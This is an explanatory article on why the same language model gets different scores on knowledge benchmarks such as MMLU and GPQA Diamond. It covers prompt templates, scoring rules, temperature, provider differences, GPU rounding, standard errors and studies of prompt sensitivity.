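# How prompts and evaluation setup change language models' scores on knowledge tests

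## How a language model is given a knowledge test

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from very large collections of writing, and also picks up facts from them, such as capital cities, drug interactions and the winners of obscure prizes. Researchers test this knowledge by asking the model questions with known answers and reporting the percentage it gets right. A published set of such questions is called a benchmark, and benchmark scores appear in company announcements, research papers and government evaluations.

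Two teams can give the same benchmark to the same model and report different percentages, mainly because nobody observes a model's knowledge directly. An evaluator turns each question into a prompt (all the text the model receives before it answers), runs the model under particular settings, and applies a rule that converts the output into a mark. The choices made in these steps are the test's setup, and a different setup can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

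### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A program called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a reply, the software picks one token, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a blog post by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains that an evaluator can therefore either check the probabilities of particular continuations or let the model write a reply and inspect the text.

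The probability of a continuation several tokens long is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. Such products quickly become tiny, so evaluators add logarithms instead. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, write out the calculation. For a prompt x and an answer y of m tokens,

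log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

A probability is never more than 1, so a log-probability is never more than zero, and values closer to zero mean more probable text. The natural logarithm of 0.20 is about −1.6, and that of 0.05 is about −3.0. Each extra token can lower the total but never raise it, which matters when the options in a test differ in length.

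When the model writes freely, a setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 1, it draws at random using the model's probabilities. At any other temperature T above 0, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1. A token with probability 0.30 is 1.5 times as likely as one with 0.20 at temperature 1, and 2.25 times as likely at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token. Replies can still differ from run to run, for example because of how a provider batches requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

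### Four benchmarks

Free-text answers are hard to mark because the same fact can be worded correctly in many ways. Biderman and colleagues point out that the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are themselves language models, the kind of system being tested. Most benchmark designers avoid this problem by restricting the form of the answer.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. GPQA Diamond is far smaller and harder. It has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, taken from a collection on which PhD-level experts score 65% in their own fields, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for one version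 of the test.

SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), has 4,326 short questions without answer options. Each has one indisputable answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A second language model marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so abstention (declining to answer) is counted separately from a wrong answer. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions in 38 categories. The questions invite popular misconceptions, for instance about what happens to people who crack their knuckles. The main version calls for a full-sentence answer, and "I don't know" counts as truthful. A multiple-choice version uses the same questions.

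### The evaluator's choices

Evaluators usually use a harness, which is software that builds the prompts, runs the model and computes the score. Whoever configures the harness makes several decisions before it produces a score.

The prompt may open with a system message, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text. The instruction for the test itself follows. For MMLU, it begins "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about" and ends with the subject. Layouts differ in whether they mark the question with "Question:", "Q:" or nothing, whether they label the options "A." or "(A)", and where they break lines. They also differ in spacing, which matters because most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as two different tokens, as Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) observe in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for these decisions.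 If the option label "A" starts a line and the answer "A" follows "Answer:" and a space, the two are different tokens to the model, so *OLMES* puts a space before every label. The instruction, labels and layout make up the template, the fixed part of the prompt into which the harness inserts each question.

An evaluator can also place solved questions, called few-shot examples, before the question under test. A prompt without any is called zero-shot. Hendrycks and colleagues fixed five examples for each MMLU subject. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% with examples in the prompt and about 37.7% without them. The examples show both the task and the expected form of the answer. Base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, rely heavily on these examples. Later models mostly do not. In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*,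 Lambert dates the general switch to zero-shot prompts to early 2025.

A prompt can also tell the model to think step by step before answering, or to give only the letter of its answer. Newer reasoning models work through a problem before replying whatever the prompt says, and the evaluator sets how much effort they spend. In OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public library of test code with a table of results, the company's o4-mini model scores 73.6% on GPQA with low effort, 77.6% with the default and 81.3% with high. On SimpleQA, its scores at the same three settings are 20.2%, 20.2% and 19.3%. Longer reasoning evidently helps a model work out an answer in physics, but it seems to do very little to help it recall a fact such as who won a prize.

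Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness in a model's answers, but it can also change the quantity being measured. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore advises against using it to reduce randomness. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 ranges evenly from one third to certainty across a set of true/false questions. Its expected score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly when that chance is above one half and always incorrectly when it is below. Three quarters of the questions are above one half, so the expected score rises to 75% with no change in what the model has learned. The service that runs the model is also part of the setup, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that different providers may offer the same model with materially different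 capabilities.

If the model writes its answer, the harness must find that answer in the text. This step, called answer extraction, usually relies on a search pattern, such as "Answer:" followed by a letter from A to D. The pattern can miss a correct letter given in another form. The final choice is the scoring rule.

These choices vary even for a simple test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of model developers, compared how four public code libraries give GPQA Diamond to a model. Each library had a different combination of default settings.

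| Library | System message | Tells the model to think step by step | Form of answer in the instruction | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | none | yes | none | 0 (for models behind an API) |
| simple-evals | depends on the model | yes | last line: "Answer:" and the letter | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss | none | no | the letter of the option | 1.0 |
| openbench | "You are a helpful assistant." | no | last line: "Answer:" and the letter | 0.5 |

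### Three scoring rules and one question

An invented example shows how much the scoring rule alone can affect a model's score. The question is "What causes the seasons on Earth?" and the options are: A. The tilt of the Earth's axis; B. Distance from the Sun; C. Ocean currents; D. Phases of the Moon. The correct answer is A, and the prompt ends with "Answer:".

One scoring rule looks only at the option letters. The harness reads the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. Suppose the correct answer is A and the probabilities are 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.04. The model is marked correct, even though the four letters together hold only 0.44 of the probability and the token "The" has 0.30, more than any letter.

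Under generated-answer scoring, however, at temperature zero the model would begin its reply with "The", perhaps starting a correct sentence about the tilt of the Earth's axis. A harness that accepts only the letter A would mark that reply wrong. At temperature 1, the model would begin with "A" about one time in five. The evaluator could also choose a more lenient extraction method, which might accept the first reply.

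The remaining rule uses the likelihood of the whole option, letter and text together. Suppose the model gives the four full answers these log-probabilities:

| Option | Probability of the letter | Tokens in the full answer | Total log-probability | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.20 | 9 | −10.6 | −1.18 |
| B | 0.15 | 6 | −11.9 | −1.98 |
| C | 0.05 | 4 | −7.0 | −1.75 |
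| D | 0.04 | 6 | −12.2 | −2.03 |

C's total log-probability is 3.6 higher than A's, which makes C about 37 times as probable, but only because C is shorter. The letter C has a log-probability of −3.0 and the three tokens after it add −4.0, while the letter A has −1.6 and the eight tokens after it add −9.0. Dividing each total by the number of tokens adjusts for length, and A then scores higher, as it does when only the letters are compared. With the same model, prompt and probabilities, the answer is therefore marked correct under letter likelihood and length-adjusted likelihood, but incorrect under summed likelihood and strict text matching.

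Dividing by length can favour a long stock phrase, because its later words are nearly certain once the first few are in place. Gu and colleagues list two more corrections. One divides by the number of characters, which makes the result independent of the tokenizer. The other compares the probability of an option after the question with its probability after only the word "Answer:", log [P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:")], so that a phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common. They tested the alternatives on 15 models and ten benchmarks, leaving the list of options out of the prompt and scoring each option's text as a continuation. No single method was best in every case. They chose dividing by characters for five of the benchmarks, the comparison with "Answer:" for three, and no correction for two.

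A scoring rule can also give partial credit. Lin and colleagues score the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA by dividing the total likelihood of the true reference answers by the total likelihood of all the reference answers, true and false. The same rule would give the model 0.20/0.44, or 0.45 of a mark, if applied to the letters in the seasons example.

All three main scoring rules have been used for MMLU. Hugging Face found that the original code compared the likelihoods of the answer letters, a Stanford harness had the model generate a letter, and an early version of EleutherAI's harness compared the likelihoods of the full answers. These differences led to a dispute over a public leaderboard. Likelihood scoring needs the model's log-probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal, as Biderman and colleagues note, so outside evaluators of those models have to score generated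 text. Lambert describes scoring generated text as the standard method since about 2024 for models trained beyond the base stage.

### Accuracy and its standard error

Accuracy, p, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, n. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have written. If the draws are independent and every answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the accuracy is

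SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ),

and the range from p − 1.96 SE to p + 1.96 SE is a 95% confidence interval.

In December 2025, Inspect Evals recorded a score of 65.2% for GPT-5.1 on one pass through the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The standard error is √(0.652 × 0.348 / 198), or 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 59% to 72%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 4.7 points, so the 6.5-point lead could well be luck. Comparing the two models question by question would usually be more precise, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. At 65.2% accuracy, the standard error would be smaller on longer tests, at about 1.7 points on TruthfulQA, 0.7 on SimpleQA and 0.4 on the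 roughly 14,000 test questions of MMLU.

Part of this error comes from which questions were chosen and part from randomness in the model's replies. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces only the second part. In an example from Miller, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but further repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds. For the variation between runs alone, Lambert reports a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA and 0.22 on MMLU, from three runs each of 14 models.

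On a small benchmark, differences in scores between setups can therefore be due to chance. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature for the open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the benchmark's 198 questions are too few to distinguish that spread from chance. On a large benchmark, the very small standard error can overstate how certain a score is, because it leaves out the effect of the template and the scoring rule. These can shift the marks on many questions in the same direction, and adding questions does not average that shift away. Gu and colleagues expected formatting to matter more than the statistical gain from extra questions, so they sample only 1,000 questions from most of the larger datasets in their standard.

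## Reports of one model getting different scores on the same test

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that the MMLU score of LLaMA-65B, a language model from Meta, was far lower there than in the paper that had introduced the model. They raised the problem in a discussion thread titled *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, where participants' guesses ranged from undisclosed prompts and sampling settings to false reporting. One participant had got roughly the published score with HELM, a harness from Stanford University, and suspected that the leaderboard's figure was wrong.

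### Three programs for one benchmark

Hugging Face, which hosted the leaderboard, investigated by running eight models through three programs: the original code from MMLU's creators, HELM, and the January 2023 version of EleutherAI's harness, which had produced the leaderboard's first scores. All three put five solved examples in the prompt, followed by the question, four labelled options and the word "Answer:".

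The prompts differed only slightly. The original code opened with a line naming the subject and gave the question without a label. HELM kept the subject line, with an extra space, and put "Question:" before the question. EleutherAI's harness left out the subject line, used "Question:" and added "Choices:" above the options. The scoring rules differed more. The original code scored models by the likelihoods of the answer letters, HELM by the letter the model wrote, and EleutherAI's harness by the likelihoods of the full answers.

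| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B scored 14.9 percentage points lower under EleutherAI's harness than under HELM. On a test of about 14,000 questions, that is roughly 25 times the standard error of the difference, so chance can't explain it. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 7.7 points higher. Falcon-40B came third under the first two programs, behind LLaMA-30B, but first under EleutherAI's harness, ahead of LLaMA-65B. The models' order therefore changed with the program, contrary to the argument of one participant in the thread, who had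 said that the absolute numbers hardly mattered because every model faced the same prompt and their order would stay the same.

The original code and HELM give every model scores within 2.4 points of each other. As in the seasons example, the original rule can credit a model that would have written some other word, which HELM would mark wrong. The close scores suggest that this seldom happened once the models had seen five examples, and that the subject line's extra space and the word "Question:" made little difference to these eight models.

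EleutherAI's harness is the outlier, with only 19 points between its best and worst scores, against 38 under the original code. The scoring rule is the most likely reason. Summing log-probabilities over a whole answer favours short options, as in the seasons example, and this can make a strong model miss questions that it would get right by choosing a letter. The three weakest models score close to the 25% expected from guessing when they have to choose a letter. They may do better on full answers because true statements are often more natural text than false ones, which can help even a model that can't connect a statement to its label. The comparison doesn't prove this explanation, because EleutherAI's prompt also differed and nobody ran its old scoring rule on the original prompt.

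In the thread, the person who had implemented MMLU for the LLaMA paper explained that some questions, when preceded by five examples, were too long for the model's context (the amount of text it can take in at once). The software then cut text from the beginning of the prompt, so the result depended on the context length. Another participant warned that cutting from the end instead would remove the question the model had to answer.

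Volunteers then rewrote the MMLU part of EleutherAI's harness to follow the original code. According to figures in the thread, the new version gave LLaMA-13B 46.9%, the same as the published score, and LLaMA-7B 32.2%, compared with a published 35.1%. Hugging Face began re-running every model on the leaderboard, but did not conclude that the original method was best. Choosing the method with the highest average score would bring out the most ability, but limiting the model to four letters also helps it somewhat. A participant speaking for the harness's developers thought the choice shouldn't matter, and added that "if it does matter that's a condemnation of our eval benchmarks".

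### From one case to a general claim

*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (Kaddour, Harris and colleagues, 2023) draws the general lesson from this episode that slight changes to a benchmark's prompt or evaluation protocol can produce drastically different results. The survey lists such "brittle evaluations" among the field's unsolved problems. It adds that a model may solve a problem but fail a slightly modified version, so success on one problem is a poor guide to success on related ones, unlike with a person. Elsewhere, it says that a prompt's wording, length, blank spaces and order of examples can all change what a model writes, often in unintuitive ways, and that little theory explains why one phrasing works better than another.

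Kaddour and colleagues' evidence on benchmark scores is narrower than their claim. They cite Hugging Face's comparison for the effect of the scoring method, and Jain and colleagues for the effect of small changes to the prompt. Jain and colleagues found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions are likely to be more sensitive to such changes. Kaddour and colleagues call their work an opinionated review, and they ran no experiment of their own on either point.

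A survey of this kind can show that several groups of researchers had met the problem by 2023, and it can direct readers to their experiments. It is a poor guide to how large the effect usually is, because surprising failures are more likely to be written up and cited than tests on which nothing changed. The survey also includes the leaderboard case, so the two shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. "Drastically" fits only some of the models in that case. LLaMA-65B's three scores differ by up to 15 points, but LLaMA-7B's differ by at most 1.2.

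### Developers' figures and outside figures

The leaderboard dispute concerned open models, which anyone can download and run. A score is harder for outsiders to check when the developer keeps the model on its own servers and doesn't publish the full prompt. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Mai and Liang set out to check the scores that developers had reported for 25 models. They tested every model on all 57 subjects, with the same five examples per subject and, as far as possible, the same prompt. Each model had to write the letter of its answer.

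One of their reasons for doing this was a disagreement over Google's Gemini. Its developers reported 71.8% on MMLU with five examples, whereas Akter and colleagues independently got 65.22% in 2023 with the same number of examples. Mai and Liang got 70.0% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, which closes most of the 6.6-point gap. Akter and colleagues' setup could therefore have been the unusual one, so the outside figure in such a dispute isn't necessarily the true one.

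A more consequential mismatch appeared in Google's announcement of the larger Gemini Ultra, which compared that model's score of 90.04% with the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. GPT-4 had answered after seeing five examples. Gemini Ultra had used a more elaborate procedure, in which the model writes out many lines of reasoning and takes the most common answer, or uses a single answer given without written reasoning if they disagree too much. With five examples and without this procedure, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. The procedure raised its score by 6.3 points, from 2.7 points below GPT-4's to 3.6 points above it.

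Across all 25 models, the differences were smaller than in the leaderboard case. The largest was 5.0 points, for Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which scored 73.5% on HELM against a reported 78.5%. Eight of the models were available only through their developers' services, and all eight scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. Of the 17 open models, 13 scored slightly higher than reported, and the average difference was a gain of half a point. These differences changed the order of some pairs of models. For example, Claude 2.1 led the open model Qwen1.5-72B by one point in the developers' figures but trailed it by 3.9 points on HELM.

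Some companies with closed models may well have searched for the prompts that suited their models best. Mai and Liang criticise developers for leaving out details of their prompts and for testing internal versions of models that outsiders can't use, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. But a standard prompt can also put a model at a disadvantage. Anthropic's service rejected any prompt for Claude 2 that was not laid out as a conversation between a human and an assistant, so the standard prompt had to change. Claude 3 accepted the examples but replied in full sentences until Mai and Liang added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." A harness that looked only for a letter would have marked many of its correct sentences wrong. The average difference of 3.1 points could come from developers' prompts that favoured their models, standard prompts that put the models at a disadvantage, or different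 versions of the models, and the two sets of scores are not enough to tell which.

### One open model on several services

By the time Epoch AI looked into the problem, reasoning models had replaced the base models of 2023, and tests mostly used generated answers instead of likelihoods. The four public libraries it compared on GPQA Diamond differ in prompt layout and default settings. The gpt-oss library puts its instruction after the question, while simple-evals and openbench put theirs before it. Some libraries label the options "(A)" and others "A)".

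These differences had no clear effect. The range of 74% to 80% that Epoch AI found for gpt-oss across prompts and temperatures, at high reasoning effort, amounts to about 12 of the 198 questions. At the midpoint of 77%, the standard error of one score is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) = 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points.

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times that of a single score, or 4.2 points. The observed difference of 6 points is less than the 8.3 points (1.96 standard errors) needed to make chance an unlikely explanation by the usual 95% standard.

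This calculation allows too much for chance, because every setting used the same questions, so differences in their difficulty partly cancel out. A stricter version counts only the questions marked right in one run and wrong in the other. If there are d of these, the standard error of the difference in correct answers is at most about √d, so a gap of 12 is compatible with chance only if d is at least 38. But comparing the highest and lowest of several settings allows too little for chance, because they lie further apart than two settings picked in advance. The most direct evidence is that Epoch AI saw about as much variation when the implementation stayed the same.

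The prompt may still have affected gpt-oss's scores. By the simpler formula, a test would need about 380 questions to detect a 6-point difference at this level of accuracy, and about 1,500 to detect a 3-point difference. The result does rule out an effect as large as LLaMA-65B's for this model and this test. Epoch AI also found that the GPQA Diamond scores reported by developers matched independent runs, and judged that the prompt now usually matters little for reasoning models on simple benchmarks. The 2023 survey, by contrast, warned that larger and more heavily trained models tend to be more sensitive to the prompt.

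Epoch AI ranks the choice of provider, the company running the model, as the largest source of variation in its results. Anyone may host an open model, and many companies sell access to the same one. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss-120B and a handful of Chinese models, including GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3 235B, on GPQA Diamond through several providers. It kept everything else constant and averaged four runs. Every model's score differed between providers, though by more for some models than for others.

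Most of the causes it identified have nothing to do with knowledge. Some providers refused requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty or incomplete replies. Several cut replies off at a lower length than they advertised. This is a serious problem for reasoning models such as gpt-oss-120B, which needs room for more than 32,000 tokens to do the test properly. A few requests ran past a ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated part of its own text until it ran out of space. In one case, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, failed to transmit the chosen reasoning effort to Amazon's Bedrock service, so gpt-oss scored the same there whether the evaluator had asked for low, medium or high effort.

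Many of these faults became wrong answers in the scores, because Epoch AI tried each failed request up to three times and then marked it incorrect. Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly when its reply arrives, but 8% of its replies never arrive. Its score would be 0.75 × 0.92, or 69%. That score fairly describes the service a customer would get, but it understates what the model knows by 6 percentage points. For the scores on its own benchmarking site, however, Epoch AI almost always resolves such errors before publishing.

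Other causes can leave no visible error. Providers use different software to run a model, and that software may contain bugs or an outdated chat template, the hidden markup that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. How a provider divides a large model among several chips also has a small but measurable effect. These problems are worst for new models, because providers are still finding the bugs. In Epoch AI's tests, providers were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, then a recent release, than at serving the more established Qwen3. Independent evaluators want to publish scores for a new model as early as possible, when the scores are least reliable.

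The format in which requests are sent to a model can also affect its score. Most providers accept a common format that OpenAI devised, but some models do better with their own developer's format. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between the two on tau-bench, which tests how a model deals with simulated customers over many turns. The difference is probably smaller on knowledge tests, where each question needs only a single answer.

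### Why identical requests return different answers

Even when nothing is broken, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Random sampling explains this at temperatures above zero, but answers often vary even at temperature zero, where they should be identical. The person who ran MMLU for the LLaMA paper said in the 2023 thread that the results were "not 100% deterministic", and suspected that the cause was the graphics processors (GPUs) that most models run on.

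*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) explains the cause. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token. A GPU does many of them at once, in an order that depends on what else it is doing, and providers normally process several customers' prompts together in a batch to save time. Other customers' prompts can therefore change the last digits of the calculation behind an answer.

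This usually changes nothing, because the most probable token stays the most probable. But if the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.412 and 0.410, a shift of a few thousandths can reverse their order. The model then writes a different token and continues from it, so the rest of the reply may also differ.

Fu and colleagues measured the size of the shifts by looking at token probabilities instead of the finished text. They used four models small enough to run on a single GPU, with chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. They put an MMLU question into a batch with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other randomly chosen questions, repeated this with different sets of other questions, and recorded the standard deviation and range of each token's probability. They stopped comparing once any two replies diverged, so the tokens they compared always followed identical text. The shifts were similar across all the models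 and chips. They were significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1.

Much of this pattern comes from how a model calculates probabilities. Its last step converts each token's raw score into a probability p. If rounding changes one token's score by a small δ, its probability changes by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01δ when p is 0.99. Rounding errors therefore affect the probabilities much less when one token has nearly all the probability than when two tokens are about equally likely.

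Longer replies are also more likely to diverge, because each token is another chance for a switch. If that chance were one in 10,000 at each token, a one-letter answer would almost never change, but about 39% of 5,000-token replies would contain at least one switch. Many of those replies would still reach the same final answer. Fu and colleagues therefore expect models that write shorter answers to be less affected. The old MMLU procedure was close to the best case because it used only a single letter, and a reasoning model working through GPQA is much more likely to be affected.

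Rounding can explain a changed answer to one question, but it is unlikely to explain a large change in a benchmark score. It can turn near-tied answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so over thousands of questions the gains and losses mostly cancel. LLaMA-65B's 15-point shortfall must have come from something that pushed many answers in the same direction.

A model's score on a test can change because the model itself has changed. Kaddour and colleagues point out that a company can retrain or replace the model behind its service without telling anyone. They cite Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June. A model that had merely forgotten how to identify primes would still be right about half the time on a balanced test of yes-or-no questions. The 2.4% score suggests that the model had switched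 to giving the opposite answer almost every time, so the drop may reflect a change in its default reply more than a change in its arithmetic.

### Chatbots in public use

The public mostly uses language models as chatbots, where all these sources of variation are present at once and few are visible. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) gives the first results of a project in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 of these questions by hand. Some questions were simple factual ones, and others concerned contested civic topics, such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was consistency, meaning that a chatbot should give materially the same answer from day to day and when the question is reworded.

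Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But the charity found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Chatbots also repeatedly presented outdated figures as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

When a model answers a question incorrectly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, it is hard to tell why. The software may have sampled different tokens, the company may have updated the model or its system message, or a web search may have returned a different page. Asking once a day can't show whether the difference came from chance or from a change in the system. Asking 20 times each day would help. If 10 of the 20 answers were right on both days, chance would be the likely explanation for the differing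 answers, whereas a rise from 2 right answers to 18 would suggest that the system had changed.

The States United Democracy Center (2026), an American organisation, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections from the autumn of 2025 and the winter of 2026. The chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half of the time. A figure like this can depend on whether testers type their questions into a chatbot's public website or use a developer interface, which lets programs send questions directly to the model.

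The two routes can give different results because companies add features to a chatbot that are not part of the model. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* recorded that, during the 2024 campaign, Anthropic announced a trial in which election questions to the Claude chatbot would bring up a pop-up directing American users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting site. Anthropic said it did not retrain its model often enough to provide real-time information. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes similar additions to ChatGPT, which can search the web and was to display voting information from Democracy Works, the organisation behind TurboVote. A program that collects only the model's text could miss a pop-up, and a model without a search tool has to rely on what it learned in training, even if a deadline has since changed.

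Suppose testers use the developer interface and find that one chatbot gives twice as many wrong answers about voting as another. To learn whether the interface affected the result, they would have to ask the same questions on the same days through both the developer interface and the public chatbots. Without that comparison, the result applies only to the chatbots as accessed through the developer interface. Even with it, a ranking of the products wouldn't show which model knows more about voting, because the products also differ in their search tools and safeguards.

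## Experiments that change the instructions, layout and examples around a question

In the leaderboard dispute, the prompt and the scoring rule changed together, so nobody could say exactly how much each contributed. A controlled experiment keeps the model, questions, correct answers and scoring rule the same and changes only the template, in ways that preserve its meaning. Researchers usually report the spread, the gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across all the templates tested.

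### Equivalent layouts

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They treated a template as a row of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. They could vary the separators, the spacing, the capitalization of the descriptors and the style of any list labels, so "(A)" could become "[A]" or a Roman numeral. The wording of the descriptors had to stay the same, so "Passage: … Answer: …" and "PASSAGE: … ANSWER: …" counted as equivalent, but "Passage" could not be replaced with "Text". Every prompt for a task used the same solved examples in the same order.

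Testing 320 layouts on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 answers for each task, so Sclar and colleagues searched for the best and worst layouts with only 40,000. They used Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for each layout's accuracy. At each step, it draws a random value from every distribution and tests the layout with the highest draw on another small batch of questions. Most of the answers therefore go to layouts that look promising or have had little testing. They used the first half of the answers to search for the best layout and the second half to search for the worst in the same way. In a trial with 51,200 answers per task, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, whereas dividing the answers equally among the layouts came within 4 points.

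Most of the 53 tasks involved classification, such as naming the type of stereotype in a passage, and few resembled a test of factual recall. With one solved example in the prompt, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B, with a maximum of 87.6, and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, with a maximum of 56.2. The two models' figures are not directly comparable, because Sclar and colleagues scored LLaMA-2-70B by the probabilities of the options and GPT-3.5 by the start of its written reply.

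Some of this spread is luck, because the best and worst of 320 scores would differ even if all the layouts were equally good. Suppose switching between any two layouts changes whether the model's answer is marked correct on 100 of the 1,000 questions, with gains and losses equally likely. Two layouts picked in advance would typically differ by about 1 point, but the best and worst of 320 would differ by about 4. GPT-3.5's median spread of 6.4 points is not far above 4, so its real sensitivity to layout on a typical task may have been small. Luck can't explain spreads of 17 or 56 points.

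A single small edit sometimes changed accuracy greatly. On the stereotype task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. A model that could tell the passages apart might still score as low as 4.3% if it always gave the rarest of the four possible answers. Most edits had much smaller effects. When Sclar and colleagues scored answers by probability, 11% of single edits changed accuracy by 5 points or more. The effects were also hard to predict. Two edits in a row moved accuracy in the same direction about a third of the time, as often as would happen if the three scores were in random order. An evaluator therefore can't find a good layout by improving a poor one step by step.

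A good layout for one model was often a poor one for another, so the choice of layout can change which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, the other led by at least 2 points under a different layout 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in about three quarters of these reversals.

### Instruction wording and combined changes

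Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied only the wording of the instruction. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and removed faulty versions by hand, which left roughly 200 per task. They then ran up to 16 open models on 100 examples with each version. Replacing the word "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28% on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46%.

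To measure how far the instructions agreed on which models were best, they used a statistic called Kendall's W. If m instructions each rank n models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks and R̄ is the average of those sums, then

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / [m²(n³ − n)].

If two instructions rank three models in the same order, the models' ranks add up to 2, 4 and 6, and W is 1. If the orders are opposite, each model's ranks add up to 4, and W is 0. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On 15 harder tasks, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87, but even there T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one instruction and ninth under another.

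A score on 100 examples has a standard error of about 5 points when accuracy is near 50%, so closely matched models can swap ranks by chance. Mizrahi and colleagues found differences between instructions that were too large to attribute to chance on 21 of the 25 tasks. The evidence is weaker for factual knowledge. On a separate set of questions about Hindu mythology, with instructions that people had paraphrased, W was 0.56, but a significance test showed no clear effect of the instruction.

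Real templates differ in many ways at once, so *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 instruction wordings, six styles of option label, seven separators between options, six option orders, and either no solved examples or five. This gave 6,552 prompts for each question. The study used 100 questions from each of 78 sets, many of them MMLU subjects, and released about 250 million predictions from open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

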